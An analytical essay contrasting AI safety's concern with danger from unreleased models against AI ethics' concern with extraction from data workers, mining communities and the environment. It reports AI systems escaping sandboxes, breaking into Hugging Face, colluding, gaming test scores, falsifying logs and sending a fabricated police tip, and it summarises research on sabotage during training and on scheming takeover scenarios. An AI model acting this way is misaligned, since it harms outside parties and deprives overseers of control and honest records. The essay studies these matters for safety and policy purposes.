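# Two senses in which building AI can be harmful: danger before release and extraction from workers, communities and environments

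## What it means to say that building an AI system does harm

Most discussion of the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns what finished systems do once people use them. Building a system can also do harm, as researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have argued, but the two groups mean different things by this. Safety researchers worry that a model may be dangerous while its developer is training, testing or storing it, or using it in-house. Ethics researchers are concerned with the harm that production does to the people who label data, the communities beside mines and data centres, and the environment.

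Both concerns are easier to place with a particular model in mind. Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. The American company Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026) alongside it in April 2026. The *System Card* runs to more than 240 pages and covers training and testing in detail, which makes Mythos Preview a good model to follow, although the first part of the story has to come from other sources.

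### From the mine to the first users

Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which perform many calculations at once and sit in servers made mostly of metal. A standard server weighs about 15.8 kg. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, 12.27 kg of that is iron and related alloys and 2.65 kg is other base metals, with roughly a kilogram of copper. Copper mining can leave acid drainage and heavy metals in soil and water. AI hardware also needs cobalt, lithium, tantalum and rare earths, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists habitat destruction and water pollution among the effects of extracting them. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) notes that about three quarters of the world's mined cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

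Figures for the chips themselves are scarce. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated the environmental impact of producing each of 174 Nvidia workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024. Their model adds the impacts of the processor (by area), the memory (by capacity) and a fixed amount for everything else on the card. Carbon emissions per card rose over the period. Metal depletion stayed roughly flat, but the model makes that result almost certain, because the fixed amount accounts for nearly all of the metal and is the same for every card.

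This stage's share of the environmental impact depends on which impact one measures. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) attributes about 20% of the carbon footprint of training and close to 100% of the metal depletion to making the hardware. The system card for Mythos Preview has no section on chips, minerals or energy, so this report has to rely on general figures like these. Ethics researchers have studied this stage closely, but safety researchers mostly have not, which makes sense given their focus on dangerous models, since no model exists yet.

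The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides development into six stages: collecting and cleaning data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, deployment and release, and monitoring and updates. It leaves out mining and chip manufacturing, which come before the first stage. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also engages crowd workers through outside platforms to compare a model's answers, assess their safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. This is data work, meaning paid human labour that produces, labels or checks the data for training and testing models. Anthropic writes that it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe working practices. Its one-paragraph description of this work omits wages,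 countries and the number of workers, which an ethics researcher would ask about first.

In pre-training, the developer runs enormous quantities of data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Whenever the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections. These strengths, called weights, are numbers stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

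Safety researchers' interest begins with training. A model can acquire a dangerous capability, an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It can also misbehave while it is still being trained. Mythos Preview sometimes got around the network restrictions of its training environment and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on its task. Anthropic saw attempts in about 0.05% of training episodes and successes in about 0.01%. Ethics researchers studying the same weeks of computing would consider the electricity used and the water that cools the servers.

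Early signs that the model was unusually capable led Anthropic to delay internal use for 24 hours while it checked whether the model might act against the company's interests. It had not done this with earlier models. It found no coherent hidden goals and began using the model internally on 24 February 2026. Only after that did it discover the worst behaviour. Anthropic counts a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In a separate test, a simulated user told one of those versions to break out of a secured computer. It did, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on obscure but public websites. Anthropic eventually judged the risk manageable, but concedes that it did not know how large the risk was when it first used the model.

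*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Release, which many writers call external deployment, means making a model available outside that organisation. By 7 April, six weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began, Anthropic had offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity and had decided against general release.

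### Two communities and two notions

AI safety and AI ethics are research communities that ask different questions and whose members largely co-author with others in their own community. Both took formal shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Safety researchers concentrate on keeping capable systems reliable and under human control, and most want to avoid catastrophe. Ethics researchers concentrate on fairness, accountability and who is being harmed by AI now. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the two literatures and found that AI ethics covers present and near-term effects on working conditions and the environment much more than AI safety does, while topics such as self-improving agents are mostly confined to AI safety. The production of AI is only one of the subjects each field studies.

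Many researchers work in both AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had a mixed profile. That figure probably overstates the overlap, since one keyword from the other field's list is enough to make an author "mixed", and only 9.5% of the papers were themselves mixed.

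*Pre-deployment process risk* is the chance of serious harm from training, testing, storing or internally using an AI model, whether or not anyone releases it. *Extractive harm* is loss or damage that AI production causes to the people and places that supply its labour, data, minerals, energy or land, while most of the benefit goes elsewhere.

Both names are labels for this comparison rather than settled terms in their fields. A safety researcher would more likely speak of internal deployment risks or weight theft. An ethics researcher might speak of footprints or of the value chain, meaning the linked firms, workers and places that make a product and how they share its gains and costs. Tubaro, whose term "dual footprint" covers AI's environmental and social harms together, prefers "value chain" to "supply chain", which describes only the flow of inputs.

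Danger before release and extraction could both be classed as *harm of production*, meaning harm from making an AI system rather than from what the released system does. However, danger is a chance of injury, unlike the losses that extraction causes, and it is not obvious that a chance of injury is itself a harm.

The word "externality" seems to fit both senses. It means a harm that an activity causes to people who take no part in the decision to carry it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the word in its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) for the risks that merely possessing or internally using a powerful model can create for the public. The word applies equally well to the damage a copper mine does to a river below it.

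### Harm from production and harm from behaviour

A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write scam messages harms people through the output of a released system. Bengio and colleagues count this among the well-documented misuses of AI, but say that systematic data on how common or severe it is remains limited.

Tubaro reports that many young data workers in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, still live with their parents because their pay is so low relative to the cost of living. Most have degrees, and their formal employers work largely for French technology start-ups. "Externality" is an awkward word for the low pay, since the workers agreed to the job. It better describes the burden on their parents, who made no such agreement but in effect cover part of the cost of the labour. The low pay and the burden on parents are the same whether the resulting AI system turns out to be helpful,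 harmful or useless.

A rough test of whether a harm comes from building a model is whether it would still have happened if the developer had deleted the model the day before release. Nobody could then have used the model for a scam, but the workers would still have been paid the same low wages and the copper would still have been mined.

The test is harder to apply when the model itself does something while it is being built. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models had broken out of a testing environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). In one sense this is harm from behaviour, because the models' actions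 caused a break-in at an outside company. But it happened during a test, and cancelling a later release would not have undone it, so it belongs with harm of production. The other class covers what systems do in the hands of outside users, so the classification depends heavily on whether the harm occurs before or after release.

### Why release is an imperfect boundary

Developers often release a model in stages, or in different forms to different users. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In June 2026 it released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. The public therefore has the model only with those safeguards in place.

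Internal use also continues after sales begin. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models start inside the company and go public later, while others never leave. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects the word "exclusively" in the usual definition of internal deployment. It instead counts any model that does privileged work inside the laboratory, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, even if the model is also on public sale. It calls models that only the developer can reach "unreleased models". That seems the better definition for a regulator deciding what companies must report, but the narrower one is more useful for a comparison that depends on what happens before release.

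Data work also continues after release. Besides the preparation of training data, Tubaro describes two tasks that go on while customers use a system: verification, in which workers check its output, and impersonation, in which people assist or quietly replace an algorithm that cannot handle an unusual case. Developers also keep adjusting released models in response to feedback.

An AI system keeps using energy after its release. GPT-4 was ChatGPT's main model for about 25 months after it was released, according to *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026). Estimates of the emissions from training it range from about 4,200 to 9,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the lower ones rest on speculative figures for the amount of computation. Those emissions stopped when training ended, but answering queries used more energy for as long as people asked them. That energy is needed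 to supply the system, whatever the answers contain, so it fits more naturally with production than with behaviour, even though it is used after release.

Theft is a different sort of exception. A company can end the dangers of public access by withdrawing a model, and the dangers of internal use by no longer using it. But as METR observes in a footnote, thieves can take the weights for as long as the company keeps them, even if nobody is running the model. This danger starts when training has produced something worth stealing, and it continues after release unless the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Theft then no longer matters, but nobody can recall the copies.

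"Before release" is therefore shorthand for a set of activities, some of which continue after release. Safety and ethics researchers both have reasons to object to them, sometimes in the same month. One issue of Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter covered both the Hugging Face attack and the nationwide protests against data centres that July. It is less clear what else the two notions of harm have in common. They might share a structure, if in both cases one party decides and gains while others bear the harm without a say. They might share a cause, such as pressure to build larger models sooner. They might share a remedy, if some rule or form of disclosure would reduce both. Or they may be separate problems that arise at the same stage of the process.

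## Danger before release, as AI safety understands it

In an essay published in January 2025, METR briefly and clearly stated safety researchers' concern about unreleased models. METR argued against concentrating on testing models shortly before public release, which was the focus of most companies' safety policies and much earlier work by outside evaluators, including METR.

Testing ordinary products before they are sold makes sense because the people most at risk are the ones who will use them. Carmakers crash-test their cars, and toy makers check that small parts will not choke a child. A car that never leaves the factory endangers hardly anyone, but METR claims that a powerful AI model can endanger a great many people without leaving the company.

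### METR's argument

METR argues that precautions have to start before the pre-release test, because possessing a powerful model, or using it inside the company, can seriously harm people outside. By the time of a test just before release, the company has already trained and stored the model, and quite possibly used it, so the test cannot prevent harm from those activities.

The premise about timing is close to a truism, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that an unreleased model can hurt outsiders. The conclusion also depends on earlier precautions working, an assumption METR does not state. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview is mixed evidence for this assumption, since the worst behaviour was discovered only after the check.

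METR considers testing before release necessary but insufficient. It also wants companies to forecast what a planned model will be able to do, and to avoid building models they could not handle safely. At a minimum, they should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. They should also secure the weights of one model before developing a stronger one, monitor what models do in-house, and publish their policies on all this, with better protection for whistleblowers.

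Shevlane and colleagues had already suggested parts of this in 2023. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities and use the results in decisions about training and security as well as deployment.

### Theft, misuse by insiders and unintended goals

METR describes three ways an unreleased model could cause harm, one of which is theft. Someone who steals the weights can use the model in ways its developer would not have allowed, and someone who steals the company's algorithmic secrets can build a similar model. Testing before release does little to protect against either kind of theft.

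Models can also be stolen after release, however. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) argue that an outside thief would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and perhaps harder. METR also concedes that keeping a model secret gives some protection. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to think that possessing a model is dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous before release than after.

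The second channel is misuse by the company's own employees, who might use a powerful model for ideological or practical ends. METR doubts that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use such a system. Employees may also have access to a more dangerous tool than any customer does. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety filters, and that Anthropic made such versions of Mythos Preview. Developers have a good reason to make them, since it is hard to test what information a model can provide if it refuses to answer.

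The third channel is a model that pursues goals nobody intended. In METR's examples, the model sabotages further AI research, copies its own weights to computers the company does not control, or wins human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, so even a test before internal use could come too late.

Delaney and colleagues assess misbehaving models and malicious employees in the same way, by asking about means, motive and opportunity. A serious incident needs all three, which helps explain why safety researchers put so much effort into access controls and monitoring. Motive is hard to establish in a person and harder in a model, but a company can restrict opportunity without knowing the motive.

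The possibility of theft is also why METR considers training harder to undo than use. After training stops, the weights remain and somebody could still steal them. The developer could in principle delete them, but METR's point holds in practice because few companies will want to destroy something that cost so much to make.

### The comparison with pathogens and nuclear technology

To support its conclusion, METR points out that governments require strict security from laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and from developers of nuclear technology, long before anyone uses the results. METR would require the same of companies whose models could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons.

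The analogy is good in that the people at risk in all these cases include many who will never be customers. It is weaker in that a pathogen can infect a technician by accident while it sits in a freezer or a dish, whereas a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it or takes it. Stored weights are therefore more like enriched uranium, where theft is the main worry, and a model in use is more like a live culture. Biologists also usually know which organisms are dangerous before they order them, while an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. That is a reason for caution, but it also makes it harder to say which training projects should face the strict rules.

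Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked at such comparisons more systematically in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They reviewed the rules for several hazardous industries, including reactor research, experimental aircraft and new drugs. They focused on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because harm from these resembles harm from AI in how fast and far it can spread and how hard it is to reverse. In those fields they found recurring requirements to assess risk, restrict access and share safety-critical information.

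METR also objects to companies developing models in secret and announcing them only at launch, because this exposes the public to risk without its knowledge or consent. The objection would hold even if a company's precautions were excellent.

### What internal use could lead to

Stix and colleagues also worked out in more detail how internal use might go wrong. They limited their analysis to two scenarios involving systems more capable than any on the market in April 2025.

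In one scenario, the company loses control. It uses a model to do AI research, the research produces a better model, and the better model takes over the research. Suppose that improved algorithms normally let a developer reach the same performance each year with a third of the computation, and that an internal model raises this threefold gain to ninefold. What used to be a year's progress would then take *t* years, where 9^*t* = 3, so *t* is half a year. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress. The yearly multiple does triple, but progress is only twice as fast, and the people who check each new model have half as long to do it. The ninefold figure is an assumption, so the calculation illustrates the danger but doesn't show how likely it is.

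The loss of control comes from scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues imagine a model given the broad instruction to improve AI research. It makes training three times cheaper, so its developers give it more resources and freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down. When it quietly bypasses one of them, the work goes better, and training reinforces the behaviour. Over time it seeks access and influence for their own sake, until so many copies are running in so many of the company's systems that the developers cannot regain control.

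For this scenario to happen, the model has to acquire the wrong goals and hide them, and the company's monitoring has to miss what is going on for a long time. The sequence can be no more likely than its least likely step. Stix and colleagues acknowledge these conditions and describe what could happen if nobody solves scheming and adequate governance is not in place.

In the other scenario, the models do exactly as they are told, and the danger comes from the people who control them. A company, or a small group inside it, uses rapid internal progress to gain economic and political power, perhaps enough to disrupt democratic institutions. Outsiders might not notice, because progress that comes from better software doesn't require the extra chips, buildings and electricity that often reveal a big expansion in computing.

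Secrecy matters much more to this scenario than to theft or scheming. If competitors, officials and the public had access to the same model, the group that built it would have much less advantage. A safety researcher who worries mainly about concentrated power therefore has a reason to want an earlier release, while one who worries mainly about misuse by outsiders has a reason to want a later one.

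How long companies use models internally before release is only partly known. Delaney and colleagues compare at least six weeks of internal use for Mythos Preview with about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For GPT-5, the record shows only that an outside evaluator had access for three weeks, so internal use may have lasted longer. Delaney and colleagues think the period has shortened, but these few cases are weak evidence of a trend.

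A shorter period before release does not necessarily mean less risk, because what a model can do and which systems it can reach probably matter more than how long the period lasts. In late 2022, GPT-4 could do little in OpenAI's research without close human help, while Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Six weeks with Mythos Preview may well have been more dangerous than six months with GPT-4.

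Outsiders have started to scrutinize how developers use their own AI models internally. A California law requires large developers to address the risks of internal use, a similar New York law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the IAPS guide describes what a good report would contain. METR has also begun to assess models that only their developers can use. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview about that work, describes a tester who spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to find ways a malicious Claude could set itself running unnoticed.

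### Misbehaviour during training

In 2025, little experimental evidence supported METR's suggestion that models might misbehave during training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) set out to provide some in *The Missing Half*.

Researchers gave language models ordinary programming exercises as part of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries answers and the successful ones become more likely. A computer runs each program the model writes, so any harmful code in it takes effect. Before each exercise, the model read a background passage. One passage introduced Bob, one of the model's developers, whose achievements would count for nothing if the company adopted another team's new model. The model solved the exercise, but its code also deleted the rival model's file. The reward depended only on solving the exercise, so the sabotage brought no extra reward. The researchers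 wanted to separate such behaviour from reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the results by how much encouragement the model needed. At level 1, the background told the model to do something harmful. At level 2, it gave a hint, and at level 3, it only described a situation that gave the model a reason to do harm. At level 4, the model came across the information in a file while working, and at level 5, it had absorbed the information in earlier training. The levels measure how independently the model acted, so a high level does not necessarily mean serious damage. The damage is classified separately, in ten categories. Six involve tampering with files, such as recorded accuracy scores or other models, three involve using up computing power, storage or memory, and one involves sending confidential data to an outside server.

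The first three levels used 108 hand-written passages, 36 per level, and eight small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Two of the eight are repeats of other models on the list with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model did something harmful.

| Level | Llama-3.1-8B | Four other models without reasoning | Three models with reasoning |
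|---|---|---|---|
| 1: told to do harm | 100% | 70–92% | 21–68% |
| 2: given a hint | 86% | 27–49% | 6–18% |
| 3: given background only | 74% | 21–29% | 3–28% |

The 74% figure appears in the abstract, but Llama is an outlier. The level 3 rate was under 30% for the other seven models, and under 6% for two of those.

Even the low rates are not entirely reassuring, because the models with reasoning tended to concentrate on the exercise and ignore the background. At level 4, Zhang and colleagues moved the same passages into a file that the model would find while looking for its exercise. With background only, the two models that had scored 3% and 6% now scored 84% and 69%. Their earlier low scores apparently reflected inattention rather than good conduct. However, the file's name indicated that it held an important message, so the test was hardly neutral.

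The evidence from Level 5 is weaker. The experimenters mixed the background into a set of 100 documents and trained Llama on them first. Harmful behaviour did not appear when one document in ten contained the background, but it did once the share reached about 30%, provided that the documents read like normal training data, such as company news. Real training data would seldom contain so much about one company, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the problem may be rare at present.

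The counting method in *The Missing Half* also makes the rates look high. The paper scores a case as harmful if the model did something harmful even once during a whole training run. Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview, which attempted to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, counts single episodes instead. At that rate, a run of 10,000 independent episodes would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one attempt, so *The Missing Half* would almost certainly count it as harmful. Both ways of counting are legitimate, and a single deleted file can matter a great deal. But a rate of 74% means that the model did something harmful at least once in 74% of cases, not that it misbehaves three-quarters of the time.

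One result seems less alarming than Zhang and colleagues suggest. When they rewarded the model only for correct programs, harmful attempts soon fell to a low level. When they also rewarded it for following instructions, harmful attempts increased. But they tested this on a level 1 case, where the instructions called for harm, so the extra reward trained the model to obey them.

The limits the researchers list include the small number of cases and the absence of large models. They conjecture that larger models would be no safer, but expect such behaviour to be sporadic under current practice because it arises only in rather specific circumstances. The study put nobody outside its laboratories at risk. It establishes that small, freely available models can do damage during training without being rewarded for it, but not how often the largest developers' models do so.

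### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outsiders did suffer harm in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of hacking ability.

Hugging Face was the main victim. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. Other victims, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another online service, had less to do with the test. In a statement it updated through the summer, OpenAI (2026) counted four affected accounts on four outside services. In two of them, the models had only read the contents.

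OpenAI was slow to find out that its models were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, knowing that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model was behind it (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and evidence of its models' involvement emerged on 20 July. OpenAI publicly took responsibility the next day. One earlier warning had come on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.

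The case strongly supports METR's premise that a model can harm outsiders before release. But it complicates the conclusion, because the harm came from a test of dangerous capabilities, the precaution METR wanted companies to take earlier. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure the most they could do. Testing earlier therefore brings some of the danger forward unless containment also improves. METR's essay did call for monitoring and security alongside tests, and the July incident suggests that those are more urgent than the tests.

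The break-in is harder to interpret as evidence about models' goals. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study part of the incident. They identified about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) that had been exchanging messages, and about 700 that joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could pass off cheating as honest work. They also tampered with records of their actions. Their aim was a good test score, which falls well short of the long-term pursuit of power in Apollo's scenario. But without being asked to, the models worked together, concealed their actions and harmed third parties to get that score.

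Other companies then checked their own tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta also reported an incident. With similar failures at three large developers, it is hard to attribute the Hugging Face break-in to one company's carelessness.

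### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more incidents. Its models had exploited software flaws on outside servers, worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee, and submitted forms on a government website when they should have stopped before submitting them.

The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. In the tip, the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a report on the AI incident website Bot Mutiny.

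The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after the event, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. They searched the site's records and found that the tip had gone into spam and never reached an investigator, but still called the delay unacceptable. In a statement that Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) carried, they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

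Anthropic attributes most of the October incidents to "persistence", by which it means a model working around a restriction when it should give up. That does not fit the false tip very well, because no restriction stood in the model's way. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms. The model had a poorly specified task, made something up to complete it, and was working on the live internet with nobody watching closely. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring works.

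Whether this incident counts as "pre-deployment" depends on what the term describes. Anthropic had published the system card for Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, and the model had been public for about nine months. The false tip is therefore not a pre-deployment harm if the term describes the model, but it is one if the term describes the activity, because Anthropic was running the model in an internal test.

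The rough test of imagining that the developer had deleted the model the day before release misclassifies this case. Without Haiku 4.5 there would have been no test in July 2026 and no false tip, so the deletion test would count the tip as harm from a released system. But no customer was involved, and the police would have received the same message if Anthropic had kept the model for research and never sold it. The deletion test works only when the developer's activity comes before release. When a company keeps testing a model after release, it is better to ask whose use of the model caused the harm.

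The Hugging Face case supports the same conclusion. The most active OpenAI model in that incident was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so the incident can't be described as happening before that model's deployment. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to the public by late August. It would be odd to put one incident into two classes because one model was released and the other was never meant to be.

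"Pre-deployment" therefore works best as a description of what the developer is doing, so "pre-deployment process risk" should include a developer's own tests and use of a model that is already on sale. Delaney and colleagues count internal use of a public model only if the internal version has enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker filters, since otherwise the company's use adds little to what customers can already do.

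Their narrower rule has some merit, since any customer could probably have got Haiku 4.5 to fill in a police form. But a developer's tests differ from ordinary use. They are automated and may run in enormous numbers, and no customer is waiting for the result who might notice that something has gone wrong. A drawback of the broader reading is that it includes incidents in which the model's capability hardly mattered. METR's argument was about powerful models, and a false tip requires only the ability to complete a web form.

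### Small damage so far

A sceptic can accept that all these incidents happened and still doubt that danger before release deserves so much attention. The incidents so far are modest compared with what METR and Apollo write about, which is stolen weapons knowledge and companies losing control of their models. They include a break-in at a technology company, a few compromised accounts and a message in a spam folder, and none is known to have physically injured anyone.

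The reply from probability is sound but limited. If the chance of a catastrophe from an unreleased model were 5% a year, the chance of three years without one would still be about 86%, so a record of that length cannot distinguish a 5% risk from no risk. It does count against much higher figures, because at 50% a year the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be only one in eight. But the reply cannot show that the risk is 5%. An argument that was compatible with any number of years without a catastrophe would be weak, so safety researchers need other kinds of evidence.

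Near misses are the most obvious candidate. The Hugging Face incident had several of the conditions a serious accident would need: capable models, reduced safeguards, concealment, and a developer that did not know for about a week what was happening. The same sequence could have done far more damage if the target had been a hospital or a bank. The false tip is a much weaker near miss because, although it shows poor supervision, it is not clear what catastrophe it was close to.

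The evidence is also lopsided, because it mostly concerns models that misbehaved during tests. In these incidents, no employee used an unreleased model to do harm, and nobody used secret progress to seize power. Unauthorised outsiders did gain access to Mythos Preview, but that is different from stealing its weights. The record of 2026 therefore confirms one of METR's three channels in a mild form, while the case for the other two still depends largely on argument. That seems enough to justify better containment and faster notification, both of which would have helped Hugging Face. It is much less clear that it would justify rules as strict as those for dangerous pathogens.

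Even minor damage can wrong the people who suffer it. Hugging Face had to work out what had happened in an attack without knowing who was behind it, and the Philadelphia police had no say in whether their website was used as a testing ground. A separate and harder question is whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm when nothing comes of it.

### When delaying release prolongs secret use

The other objection comes from within AI safety. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, accepts that internal use is dangerous and argues that delaying a model's release may do more harm than good. If the company keeps developing and using the model in-house during the delay, the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else has grows wider.

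The reasoning depends on when an AI takeover would become unavoidable. Suppose an internal model automates AI research and builds its own successor. If the first model has the wrong goals, or serves only a few people, the successor is likely to inherit the problem. By the time anyone considers releasing the successor, it may be able to pass the safety tests by deception or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Checks at release would then come too late. This argument extends METR's premise about timing from a single model to a chain of models.

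Meanwhile, the delay gives the public and governments less time to understand what AI can do and prepare for it. Outside researchers cannot study the best models or use them for safety work, and power stays with the few who have access. Sharing a model with selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, provides only some of the benefits of release. The post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. It even favors companies releasing models that can automate AI research before using them for that purpose themselves.

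The post acknowledges the main counterargument, that release gives a model to criminals and terrorists as well as to researchers, while delay gives defenders time to repair weaknesses. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release for this reason. The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says the effect over a few years is unclear and suggests that the long-run effect is harmful. Perhaps the biggest drawback of release, according to the post, is that competitors can use a public model to speed up their own AI research.

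Which side is right depends largely on which danger comes first. Delay looks sensible if models are already good enough to help with a devastating cyberattack but not to run AI research unsupervised, whereas secrecy is the larger problem if automated research is the nearer danger. Much of the post's case rests on the judgement that the catastrophic risk from models at the level of Mythos Preview is quite low. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, giving defenders a few weeks to repair them seems worthwhile even if the gap widens a little. A delay of many months is harder to defend unless the company also restricts its own use of the model in the meantime.

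METR's argument withstands the objection because METR never proposed delaying release as the remedy. It asked for earlier tests, better security and more openness about unreleased models, and it criticised secrecy itself. The objection does apply to a policy that places all its checks at release, since such a policy can prolong internal use without restricting it. The post therefore recommends that companies not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use.

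Something like this happened after the July incidents. Anthropic paused some training and some cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its work on models while it delayed the release of one called Astra. These pauses affected activities inside the companies, where METR had located the danger. They were temporary and voluntary, and the companies decided when to resume.

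## Extraction from workers, communities and land, as AI ethics understands it

Pausing a training run may reduce the dangers that concern safety researchers, but it does not help someone who labelled the training data months earlier and was never paid. Ethics researchers who study such cases often call AI an extractive industry.

### From mines to data

The idea of *extractivism* began in Latin America. Tubaro summarises it as a destructive form of appropriation that gives little in return and dates back to colonial times, when colonisers treated whole regions as stores of raw material. Scholars later extended the term beyond natural resources to other sectors, including digital industries.

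In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued that companies now appropriate everyday life in the form of data, much as colonial powers appropriated land. They called this "data colonialism". Their argument concerns almost anyone who uses a phone, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Applied to AI, it would cover the people who wrote the public web pages in Mythos Preview's training data. But the loss is harder to identify than in mining, which uses up the deposit. The author of a copied web page still has the page, but may have lost income or control.

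Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) brought these strands together. Crawford writes that producing AI depends on earth, labour and data, and calls AI an "extractive industry". Most of the research below concerns earth and labour, where the harms are easier to observe.

People outside universities also make the colonial comparison. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, which covers Kenyan workers' efforts to organise, reports that a speaker at a meeting of data workers in Nairobi likened the workers' position to Kenya's past under the Imperial British East Africa Company.

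### The argument in steps

Making AI takes labour, data and raw materials, which companies get cheaply through value chains that reach people with little bargaining power. It is unjust that these people bear much of the burden while most of the gain goes elsewhere.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI needs these inputs. More than 50,000 people labeled the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, the database behind a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition.

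In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that technology companies seldom employ data workers themselves. The companies buy the work from outside suppliers, so they don't have to manage the workers or set their wages, but they still dictate the standards. People outside the company have no claim on its profits, however much they contribute to them. If a few large buyers can also choose among many suppliers, the suppliers compete on price, which leaves workers with little bargaining power and keeps wages low. Because the work is remote, buyers can look for suppliers almost anywhere.

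Kenya shows why some places attract data-labeling work. *Human Capital* (Kinyua, 2026), an interview with the president of the country's Data Labelers Association, describes a large supply of young graduates who speak good English, have decent internet access and cannot find jobs. One person interviewed in Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* said that employers have little reason to raise pay, or even to pay what they owe, because someone is always waiting to replace a worker who leaves in frustration.

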